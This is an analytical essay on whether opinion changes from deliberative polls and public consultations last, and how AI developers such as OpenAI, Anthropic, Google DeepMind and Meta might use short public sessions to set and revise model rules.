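*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* replies directly to the argument from stability. Fishkin and colleagues write that a deliberative poll is meant to find out what a small version of the public thinks while the issues are fresh and it has engaged with the competing arguments. The group's opinion at that moment is a recommendation about what to do. Afterwards, memories fade, people go back to their usual friends and media, and the news may give them only one side. Some or all of the change will disappear, but the researchers think this "does not undermine the core purpose" of the event.

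A comparison with a jury strengthens the reply. Suppose jurors hear evidence for a week and convict. A year later they remember little of it, and one has doubts after reading a sympathetic profile of the defendant. Few people would call the verdict ill considered, because the jurors knew most about the case when they gave it. Rawls's conditions support the same conclusion. At the end of the weekend in Dallas, participants had just studied balanced materials and heard from both sides. Ten months later, during an election campaign, they were probably much further from those conditions. If the two opinions conflict, the earlier one has the better claim to being a considered opinion, and the follow-up survey partly measures memory.

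This is a good answer to anyone who treats reversion as proof that the deliberation failed, but how far it helps depends on what the recommendation is for. A government that has to decide next month whether to build a power station can ask a panel and act on its advice. But a rule that a company applies for years will affect people who may have come to oppose it, including the panel's own members. Fishkin and colleagues similarly accept that reversion is a problem for anyone hoping to create a more deliberative society, since a national deliberation would do little for self-government unless it took place shortly before an election.

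The comparison with a jury is also weaker for long-lived rules, because a verdict concerns a past event, while a rule has to fit circumstances that nobody at the session has seen. Hewitt and colleagues left proposals on immigration and several other issues out of their AI experiment because the relevant information had changed in the few years since the polls. They expect many of the questions they kept to need new polls before long. So advice can go out of date even if the participants remember every argument.

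Countries bind themselves for decades with constitutions that are hard to amend, so that passing moods can't undo careful decisions, but later citizens still have a way to change them. A developer who keeps an old recommendation because people were thinking most clearly when they made it would need to offer a similar way to change it.

### Forgotten reasons and rejected ones

Fishkin's reply also depends on why people went back to their old views. Two people might agree on Sunday that a chatbot should argue for any political position on request, and both oppose the rule six months later. One has forgotten the argument that convinced her, which was that a company takes sides when it refuses some requests. The other remembers the argument well but finds it weaker after watching machine-written letters flood a local planning dispute. A follow-up survey would record the same change for both,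 although only the first person was better informed on Sunday than six months later.

Research on misinformation shows that forgetting can bring old beliefs back. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* (2022) cites a study in which people learned that certain claims were myths. Their beliefs drifted back further after longer delays and among older adults, and memory for the corrections was also worse in both cases. In *Fake news reminders and veracity labels differentially benefit memory and belief accuracy* (2022), people's beliefs about headlines were more accurate when they remembered that the false version had been corrected, though this is only a correlation.

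These studies concern facts, and forgetting explains less about policy opinions. Dowling, Henderson and Miller found that policy opinions can drift back while people still remember the new facts. These people may have weighed the facts against something they learned later, which is a form of rejection. Or they may have stopped thinking about the facts, in which case a reminder could restore the changed opinion.

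### Whether good reasons caused the change

The argument so far assumes that the opinion at the end of a session came from weighing reasons. Neblo, in *Change for the Better?*, points out that supporters of deliberation often assume this too. They argue that deliberation is an attractive ideal and that real deliberation changes people's opinions, so institutions should use more of it. This argument relies on what Neblo calls a "buried premise", that opinions change mainly for the reasons the ideal describes. If people change their minds because a confident group member talks over everyone else, the new opinion has no more authority than the old one, however long it lasts.

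To test the premise, Neblo asked 270 students at six American universities about affirmative action, gay people serving in the military, and a flat income tax. Five weeks later the students discussed all three issues in groups of five without a moderator, and each group made a decision. After another five weeks they answered again individually. The discussions took place in 1995, when all three issues were in the news, among people who lived together.

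Opinion on affirmative action changed most. The number of students who thought it always wrong fell from 113 to 68, and the number who would give race or gender some consideration rose from 41 to 92. Recordings of the discussions help explain why. Opponents usually began by attacking quotas, and others replied that the moderate options involved none. Many opponents had little to say after that. This is rare evidence that an ordinary group discussion can change policy opinions for at least five weeks. But the students weren't surveyed on the day of the discussion, so how much of the initial change lasted is unknown.

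Neblo then derived two predictions from deliberative theory. If people stop asking what they personally prefer and start asking what the group should do, their general ideology should predict their answers less well afterwards. If discussion filters out reasons that nobody can defend in public, dislike of the people affected should also predict answers less well. Both predictions held for affirmative action. Students who disliked black people moved towards the views of those who didn't, rather than both groups moving towards the middle.

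Random answering is unlikely to be the whole reason ideology became a worse predictor of opinions. It would weaken the link between an answer and everything else about a person, but political knowledge predicted opinions on affirmative action just as well after the discussion as before. Students in a comparison sample, who had no discussion, also gave more stable answers, although Neblo did not assign them to that sample at random.

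In the flat tax discussions, most groups lacked the information they needed, and more than a third confused a flat tax with a simpler tax. The table compares the three issues. The first column comes from Neblo's counts of students who changed their answer. The last column shows how much having a dominant personality affected a student's influence on the group's decision, measured as the average change in the probability of each level of influence.

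| Issue | Same answer ten weeks later | Fall in the effect of ideology | Effect of a dominant personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action | 51% | 74% | 0.4 points |
| Gay people in the military | 69% | 21% (not significant) | 10 points (not significant) |
| Flat tax | 78% | 19% (not significant) | 26 points |

Opinions were most stable on the flat tax, where the discussions were worst. Someone who used stability to find the best-considered answers would have chosen the wrong issue. The students mostly kept their answers because they felt they knew too little to change them, while pushy members had the most influence on what the groups decided. Members of racial minorities also had less influence on that issue than on the other two. Neblo suggests that when people lack relevant experience and knowledge, social power influences decisions instead. Many questions about AI could put participants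 in that position. The evidence covers only three issues, though, and Neblo noticed the difference in quality only while coding the recordings.

Students also moved towards group members whose opinions they respected, but not detectably towards their friends. On the military question, respected members had more influence in better discussions, which Neblo takes as a sign of persuasion rather than imitation. But the analysis compares each student's final opinion with the final opinions of the people they respected, so it can't show who influenced whom, or whether the same argument convinced them all.

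Rawls excludes judgments that people make out of fear or self-interest, or without hearing everyone's side. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* says that the actual causes of the remaining, considered judgments are irrelevant to its method. An opinion that someone adopted because a domineering neighbour silenced the rest would already have been excluded, so Rawls need not disagree with Neblo about whether causes matter.

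### Changes that people do not notice

Someone whose mind is changed by a good argument might be expected to know it. Researchers in Finland checked whether participants in two citizens' panels knew when their opinions had changed. In 2006, 135 people spent a day discussing nuclear power, and in 2012, 207 people spent two days discussing immigration. Both panels had trained moderators and information packs. Afterwards, participants said whether their position had changed, and the researchers compared these reports with the answers participants had given before and after the discussions.

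Reported and measured changes of opinion were only weakly related. About a fifth of each panel said that their position had changed. In the immigration panel, these people had switched sides on an average of 3.1 out of 14 questions, but those who reported no change had switched on an average of 1.9. People whose views had become more extreme were less likely than others to say that they had changed. The researchers conclude that participants were mostly unaware of revising their opinions, except when they reversed them completely.

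That conclusion is probably too strong, because the comparison does not allow for random variation in people's answers. In the study of sacrificial dilemmas, people reversed 14% of their judgments in a week without discussing anything. At that rate, people would switch on about two of 14 questions, which is what the supposedly unaware participants did. If those switches were random, there was no change of mind to be aware of. The calculation is rough, since the subjects and scales differ, and it explains less of the switching in the nuclear panel. The result about extremes can also be explained without assuming that people were unaware, since someone who moves from "agree" to "strongly agree" can truthfully say that their position hasn't changed.

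The Finnish results are therefore a good reason not to measure opinion change by asking people whether their opinions changed. They are weaker evidence that participants changed their minds for bad reasons, because people can learn from a discussion without remembering what they thought before it.

### Four combinations

Whether an opinion lasts and whether it rests on good reasons are separate questions, and earlier studies provide an example of each combination.

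| | Lasted | Faded |
|---|---|---|
| **Well reasoned** | Affirmative action: students answered the argument about quotas, and opinion still differed five weeks later (Neblo) | The Dallas weekend: participants had balanced materials and questioned experts, but roughly none of the effect remained after ten months |
| **Poorly reasoned** | Social media: a chatbot left out the harms, and over half of its effect on beliefs about scientists' views remained after eight weeks (Velez and colleagues) | Television advertising in 2006: the effect was undetectable after about five days (Hill and colleagues) |

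The Dallas weekend is in the top row because of the conditions in which people deliberated. Nobody has applied Neblo's tests to its discussions, so some participants may have changed their minds for worse reasons than the design suggests. The bottom row could describe false claims instead of one-sided ones, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were poor at noticing a chatbot's errors.

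Four chosen examples can't show how often each combination occurs. Careful thought may still make an opinion more likely to last, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts. But a developer who kept only the opinions people still held at a follow-up would keep some that came from one-sided information and discard some that came from careful discussion.

### Judging AI by deliberative polls

These questions matter for DeliberationBench, a test in which Hewitt and colleagues use deliberative polls to judge how AI influences people. They try to avoid disputes about which changes of opinion would be harmful by judging the process that changes opinions instead of the direction of the change. If a chatbot changes people's opinions in the same way as a fair discussion does, they take this as initial evidence that its influence is acceptable.

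The researchers took 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, climate, elections, and chatbots from four polls held between 2019 and 2023. 4,088 Americans rated proposals on one topic, talked to one of six AI models, such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters of the participants discussed the topic, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in ratings after the conversations with the average change in the original poll.

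Proposals that had gained support through deliberation also tended to gain support through the chatbots, and the six models had very similar effects. People who talked about travel showed no such pattern. About 44% of those who discussed the topic said the chatbot had changed their views, though the Finnish results suggest treating such reports with caution.

The match was only partial. In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chatbot conversations, the gap was practically unchanged and opinions were slightly more spread out, though the increase in spread did not differ significantly from that in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

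The benchmark uses only the surveys taken before and immediately after each poll. Its proposals on taxes and benefits come from the Dallas event, where participants' average views on the economy had mostly returned to their starting point ten months later. This is no problem on Fishkin's view, because the benchmark compares one set of fresh opinions with another. It is a problem if the argument from stability is right, because a chatbot could score well by moving people towards positions that deliberators soon gave up.

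Fading changes the score only if some shifts fade proportionally more than others. Suppose deliberation moved opinion on three proposals by 9, 6 and −3 points, and a chatbot's effects followed the same pattern, giving a correlation of 1. If every poll shift fades to a third of its size, the shifts become 3, 2 and −1, and the correlation is still 1. But if the first shift disappears and the others remain, they become 0, 6 and −3, and the correlation falls to 0.58. In Dallas, the fading differed widely between subjects. Researchers could check the benchmark by recalculating the scores with later answers, wherever a follow-up survey repeated the same questions.

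The chatbot's influence might also last longer or shorter than the poll's. For example, a poll and a chatbot might both move opinion by 5 points, but a year later the poll's participants are back where they began while the chatbot's users are still 4 points from where they started. The chatbot may have preserved the better opinion if the poll's participants only forgot their reasons, but if they found that the reasons were poor, it has left its users with an opinion that the participants rejected. DeliberationBench would give the same score in both cases. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls, partly because a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than a poll does.

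### Telling forgetting from rejection

A follow-up survey that did more than repeat the original questions could show why opinions reverted. For example, researchers could randomly choose half of the participants to reread a balanced summary of the arguments before answering. Half of the control group would read it too, because the summary might change anyone's opinion.

Suppose a session raised support for a rule by 10 points, and only 3 points of that gain remain six months later. Among participants who then reread the session's summary, the gain is back up to 9 points. Reading the same summary raises support by 2 points in a control group that never attended. Rereading therefore restored 6 of the 7 lost points, 4 more than the summary added in the control group. That would suggest that participants had mostly forgotten the reasons they heard in the session. If rereading hardly moved them,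 they would more likely have rejected those reasons or found better ones.

When a reminder of the arguments restores an opinion, the arguments may have convinced people again because they are good, or only because they are once more the easiest to recall. Another survey a few weeks later, without a further reminder, would show whether the restored opinion fades in the same way as the original one. If it does, people need to be reminded of the reasons to keep holding the opinion, but researchers still won't know whether those reasons are good.

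Researchers should also ask about memory and belief separately. *Debriefing works* (2023) recommends this for studies of misinformation, because people can remember a claim they no longer believe. The experiments in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (2025) test both whether people remember a correction and what they now believe. After a discussion, researchers could show participants a list that includes arguments they heard and others they didn't, then ask them to pick out the ones they heard and rate how convincing each one is. Participants who don't recognise an argument from the discussion have forgotten it. Those who recognise it but rate it as weak have rejected it, and those who still rate it as strong may have found a stronger one on the other side.

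Presenting people with new counter-arguments would test whether their opinions rest on reasons. Broockman and Kalla showed voters a hostile advertisement and found that the effect of canvassing persisted, but stubborn people and thoughtful people can both resist an advertisement. A better test would randomly give participants either a strong or a weak argument that had not come up in the session. A separate group would rate the arguments' strength beforehand. People with considered opinions should change their views more in response to the strong argument. If participants resist both, they may just be stubborn, and if they give way to both, they probably had no firm reasons for their opinions.

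The most direct method is to show people their own earlier answers and ask which one they endorse, but their endorsement is weak evidence because people can also defend answers they never gave. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, secretly altered Swedish voters' survey answers during an election campaign and asked them to explain the altered views. The voters noticed no more than 22% of the alterations. In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), false feedback about their answers made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least briefly.

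In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) repeated the choice blindness procedure in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident about the altered answers, even when they had not noticed the alteration. Researchers could therefore show participants their answers from before and after the session in random order, without saying which came first or that either is their own, and ask for a choice, a reason and a confidence rating. If someone had forgotten the arguments but, after reading them again, confidently chooses the answer from the session, a developer has some reason to follow that answer, even in a rule meant to last. If the person remembers the arguments and can explain what was wrong with them, the developer has a reason to revise the rule.

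## How developers use short public sessions to set AI values

A developer has to contact participants again to find out why they changed their minds. The published results of the main exercises on AI behaviour come from people who gave their views once, or just before and just after a session. The exercises required very different amounts of thought, from a few dozen votes on a list of rules to several small-group discussions and a panel of experts.

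### Voting on a list of rules

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 US adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants saw one rule at a time, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and voted to agree, disagree or pass. They could add rules of their own, and could stop after 40 votes. They did not discuss the rules, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that discussion could have produced "a more reflective public voice".

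After the researchers had removed duplicates and unusable suggestions, 275 rules remained. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers scored each rule by multiplying the shares that agreed:

score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

The researchers kept the highest-scoring rules until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at about 0.72, so a rule equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). The researchers then reworded the rules as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and trained a research model on them. This model showed less social bias than an otherwise identical one trained on Anthropic's own rules.

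The paper describes a single round of voting. Each rule received about 140 votes on average, roughly 50 of them from the smaller group, so 85% support in that group has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. A second vote could have changed which rules near the cut-off were selected, even if nobody had changed their mind. Rules with nearly unanimous support would have been selected again, and they are probably also the ones on which individuals are most consistent, as people were with the easy kidney cases. Looking for consensus is therefore a reasonable way to find durable principles, but it mostly finds those on which a developer least needed advice.

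### Ranking a chatbot's answers

OpenAI's 2025 exercise was more demanding. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, explained the ranking, and wrote criteria for a good answer. About a third of the participants lived in the United States and the rest in 18 other countries.

Participants never reviewed the Model Spec, so the company had to infer rules from their rankings. An AI model ranked the same answers using the existing Spec, and its rankings matched those of participants about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

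OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, an AI model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. Staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality.

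The automated method judges a new rule by the rankings people gave on one occasion, which is a weakness if opinions are unstable. A rule can score well by matching hasty rankings that people would have changed a week later. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, and concedes that it would need to go back and ask people to find out whether they support a proposed change. One later survey could test both support for the changes and the stability of opinions by showing participants the draft wording and repeating a few of the original prompts.

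OpenAI also published the participants' answers for other researchers to use. Someone who trains a model on them in 2028 will be using opinions from 2025, even if OpenAI has revised its own rules since then.

### Dialogues with a question before and after

In a collective dialogue, a moderator puts open questions to hundreds of people at once. Participants write replies and vote on a sample of other people's replies, and software estimates how they would have voted on the rest. Konya, Schirch and colleagues used this method in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) to write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts.

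Each set of guidelines took about two weeks. A first dialogue with 250 to 300 Americans produced replies that had support across demographic groups, and GPT-4 turned these into draft clauses. Experts edited the draft, a second dialogue of the same size gathered criticism, and about 1,000 people voted on the result. Payments to participants came to around $10,000 per set, or $6 to $8 a person, which suggests roughly half an hour each at the stated rate of $12 to $15 an hour. Between 75% and 81% of voters supported the final guidelines.

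In the first two dialogues, Konya and colleagues asked people at the beginning and end whether the public has useful insights for guiding AI assistants, and more said yes at the end. In the final dialogue, support for the guidelines rose after people had rated the individual clauses. The researchers call these shifts "basic evidence" of deliberation, but they had no control group and did not ask again later. People who have just spent half an hour giving advice have an obvious reason to call public advice useful. Rating a series of agreeable clauses might also briefly make the whole document look better.

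Support also depended on how people felt about AI in general. Among those more excited than concerned about AI, 87% supported the medical guidelines, compared with 54% of those more concerned than excited. Only 26% of the sample were in the more concerned group, compared with 52% in a national survey by the Pew Research Center, so Konya and colleagues estimate that true support could be up to 10 points lower. Support might also fall over time if the public grew more worried about AI, even if people's views on how a chatbot should answer medical questions stayed the same.

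### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements that a group might jointly endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it mostly on groups of five people in the UK. Each person spent five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model then drafted 16 statements, a second predicted how each participant would rank them, and a simulated election used those predictions to pick a winner. The system repeated this process to produce several statements for participants to rank. They then criticised the top-ranked one and ranked revised versions. Groups got through three questions in about an hour.

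People rated their own positions before and after the hour. Group agreement was the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split four to one scored 60 points (80% − 20%). Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, but did not rise in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. The drafted statements, rather than exposure to other opinions, therefore seem to have brought people closer together.

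Tessler and colleagues also ran an online assembly of 200 people, representative of the UK population, who met for an hour a week over three weeks. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers report ratings from immediately before and after the deliberation, so these results don't show how long the changes lasted.

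People could also accept a group statement without changing their minds. In one of the main experiments, participants said in 67% of rounds that the final group statement best expressed their current view, but in 60% of rounds they reported no change of view. A developer who adopts such a statement as a rule needs people to keep accepting the wording, which they might do even if their own positions return to what they were before. Developers could easily test this by showing participants the statement again a month later.

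In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects that the system overvalues agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions in private. Privacy might prevent some short-lived changes by removing the pressure to give in to a confident neighbour, but it might also make changes less durable because participants don't have to defend their views aloud.

### Meta's forums and who agrees with whom

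Meta's Community Forums, which follow the deliberative poll format, took the most time, with each person joining up to four online small-group discussions. The 2022 forum covered bullying and harassment in virtual reality and had participants from 32 countries. The 2023 forum covered generative AI and had participants from four. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) compared 6,342 participants from the 2022 forum and 1,529 from the 2023 forum with control groups who only answered the two surveys.

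Kendall's tau measures how far participants kept their order relative to one another between the two surveys. The share of pairs of participants who switched order is (1 − tau) / 2, which is easier to interpret than tau itself. The figures are for the median question.

| | Tau, control group | Tau, participants | Pairs switching, control group | Pairs switching, participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
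| 2022 forum | 0.296 | 0.248 | 35.2% | 37.6% |
| 2023 forum | 0.385 | 0.327 | 30.8% | 33.7% |

Participants changed places with one another more than the control group did on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. The effect was very consistent in direction but small. About a third of pairs switched order without any deliberation, and the forums raised that share by two to three percentage points.

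Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra switching as a sign that people reconsidered their positions. But tau would also fall if people answered more randomly after a long event, or if they changed their minds for only a week. The analysis uses one survey from before the briefing and one from after the final expert session, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

A third survey, six months after the forum, could distinguish lasting changes of opinion from temporary ones and from noise. If people had reconsidered for good, their later ranking should resemble the one they gave right after the forum more than the one they gave before it. If they had gone back to their old views, the reverse should hold. If the extra switching was only noise, the later ranking should not especially resemble either. The control group would show how much resemblance to expect from people who had never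 deliberated.

A later survey should also follow the people who had no opinion at first, because opinions first formed during a forum may be the most likely to disappear. In 2022 the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among participants, and only from 9.4% to 7.6% in the control group. The tau analysis excludes people who started with no opinion because they gave no first rating to compare.

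The same researchers looked for causes in transcripts from another event of 617 participants recruited through American colleges. Groups moved further towards the side that speakers supported when the speakers gave examples or anecdotes, while new ideas made no detectable difference. Goyal and colleagues describe this as people adopting well-reasoned arguments. But they scored justification by whether a statement included examples or anecdotes, so a moving story could score as highly as a sound argument.

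### How long a rule has to last

Whether the duration of these opinion changes matters depends partly on how soon a developer reconsiders its rules. OpenAI released the first Model Spec in May 2024 and a major update in February 2025, announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). A catalogue entry, Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, links to a version dated 27 October 2025. There may have been smaller updates between these versions, so the gaps of nine and eight months are upper limits. In March 2026 OpenAI explained that it usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead. The company clearly doesn't intend the text to be permanent, though this planning horizon is not a timetable for revisions.

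Participants seem to want AI guidelines updated regularly. All three sets from Konya and colleagues include a clause calling for this, and 74% to 92% of voters supported it.

Developers can use less durable advice in a document they will soon revise. Fishkin's defence of fresh opinions fits this case well, because the next revision can remove any advice that turns out to reflect a passing enthusiasm.

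Regular revision removes outdated rules only if someone checks for them. A developer can revise a document ten times without touching a particular sentence, and a rule from a 2025 public session may survive because nobody has complained about it. Short revision cycles also help less than they seem to, because opinion changes fade fastest at the start. In the conversations about UK policy, about 60% of the effect had gone after a month. Even a developer that revises its rules every three months would spend most of the first cycle following opinions that many participants no longer held.

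Surveying the public again before every revision creates the opposite problem, because a developer may reverse a rule when public opinion hasn't changed. Suppose true support for a rule stays at 52%, but news and chance typically move the measured figure about 4 points up or down. The survey will then show a majority against the rule about 31% of the time, and a developer who always follows the latest majority will reverse the rule at about 43% of revisions (2 × 0.31 × 0.69).

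One solution is to require stronger evidence for changing a rule than for keeping it. If the developer drops an existing rule only when measured support falls below 45%, it will drop this one about 4% of the time. This also delays the response to real changes in opinion. If true support fell to 47%, the developer would take about three revisions on average to drop the rule, or roughly two years at eight months each. OpenAI's internal review can also hold back hasty changes, but its staff decide using their own judgment, with no published threshold.

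Within a document, it matters more for some rules than for others that the opinions behind them last. OpenAI's Model Spec contains defaults that users can override, such as the chatbot's tone, and hard rules that they can't. Someone who dislikes a default can change it with one instruction, so a mistake about public opinion does little harm there, whereas a mistaken hard rule binds everyone until OpenAI changes it. OpenAI notes that it is less likely to adopt public proposals for rules that are harder to override. This keeps most short-lived opinions out of the rules where they could do the most harm, but it also limits the public's influence to the parts that matter least.

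### What the remedies cost and what they fix

The costs below are rough calculations for 1,000 participants at the $12 to $15 an hour that Konya and colleagues paid. They leave out staff time and recruitment fees.

| Remedy | Payments to participants | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute survey some months later, with 1,000 controls | $4,000–5,000 | The developer learns how much of the average change remains |
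| Second one-hour session | $12,000–15,000 | People get more time, and a fluke of one discussion shows up |
| Five minutes of written reasons | $1,000–1,250 per question | Staff can check later whether the grounds for a rule still hold |
| Keeping only principles that pass twice | Nothing beyond the later survey | Short-lived enthusiasms drop out |
| Standing panel, one hour every three months | $48,000–60,000 a year | The developer can follow slow changes in the same people |

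The follow-up survey is the most worthwhile option, and it doesn't have to delay anything. A developer can adopt a rule provisionally after the session, survey participants and controls three months later, and confirm or withdraw the rule at the next revision. Three months should be long enough to show much of the fading in participants' new opinions, but not a slow return to old views over the following year.

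Organisers who already meet participants more than once can add a follow-up with little extra work. In an assembly with three weekly sessions on different subjects, participants could spend a few minutes of the last session re-rating the questions from the first. Two weeks is a short interval, but it is long enough to detect the opinion changes that fade fastest.

Full repeat sessions are more useful when a question is hard and people need to learn about it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and others affected gave several rounds of feedback, and the final formula weighed ten factors. Both doctors and patient groups praised it, but the process took 20 years, whereas the Habermas Machine spends about 15 minutes on a question. For AI rules,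 a few sessions over several months would be a sensible compromise, preferably with some new participants each time, because a group that keeps meeting may become attached to its first conclusion.

Written reasons help people tell when a rule no longer serves its purpose. The Model Spec once advised models to show their work before answering difficult calculations. Newer models learn to do this in training, and staff know why they wrote the advice, so they can tell it is no longer needed for that purpose. If a public session produces the rule "never discuss medication doses" and records only votes, nobody can tell whether people feared errors, which better models might reduce, or wanted doctors to keep that role. Konya and colleagues partly solve this by attaching to each draft clause the participant's reply that best supports it. Reasons don't replace a second survey, because people can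 stop caring about a reason that still holds, and can sincerely defend answers they never gave.

If a developer keeps only the principles that pass two votes, chance plays a large part in which principles near the cut-off are kept. A principle whose true support is exactly at the threshold has a 50% chance of passing each vote and a 25% chance of passing both. The developer could reduce the role of chance by averaging the two results instead of requiring two passes. When a principle fails, the developer still has to choose what the chatbot does, such as whether it writes a persuasive political essay or refuses.

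Of these remedies, only a standing panel is designed to track the same people for years, but it is also the most likely to become unrepresentative. Members learn about AI, get used to the questions and may come to feel responsible for the developer's rules, while those who lose interest leave. The developer can replace a quarter of the panel each year and ask a fresh sample the same questions. If the two groups begin to disagree, the developer will have to find out whether the panel knows more than the public or has only grown used to the developer's way of thinking.
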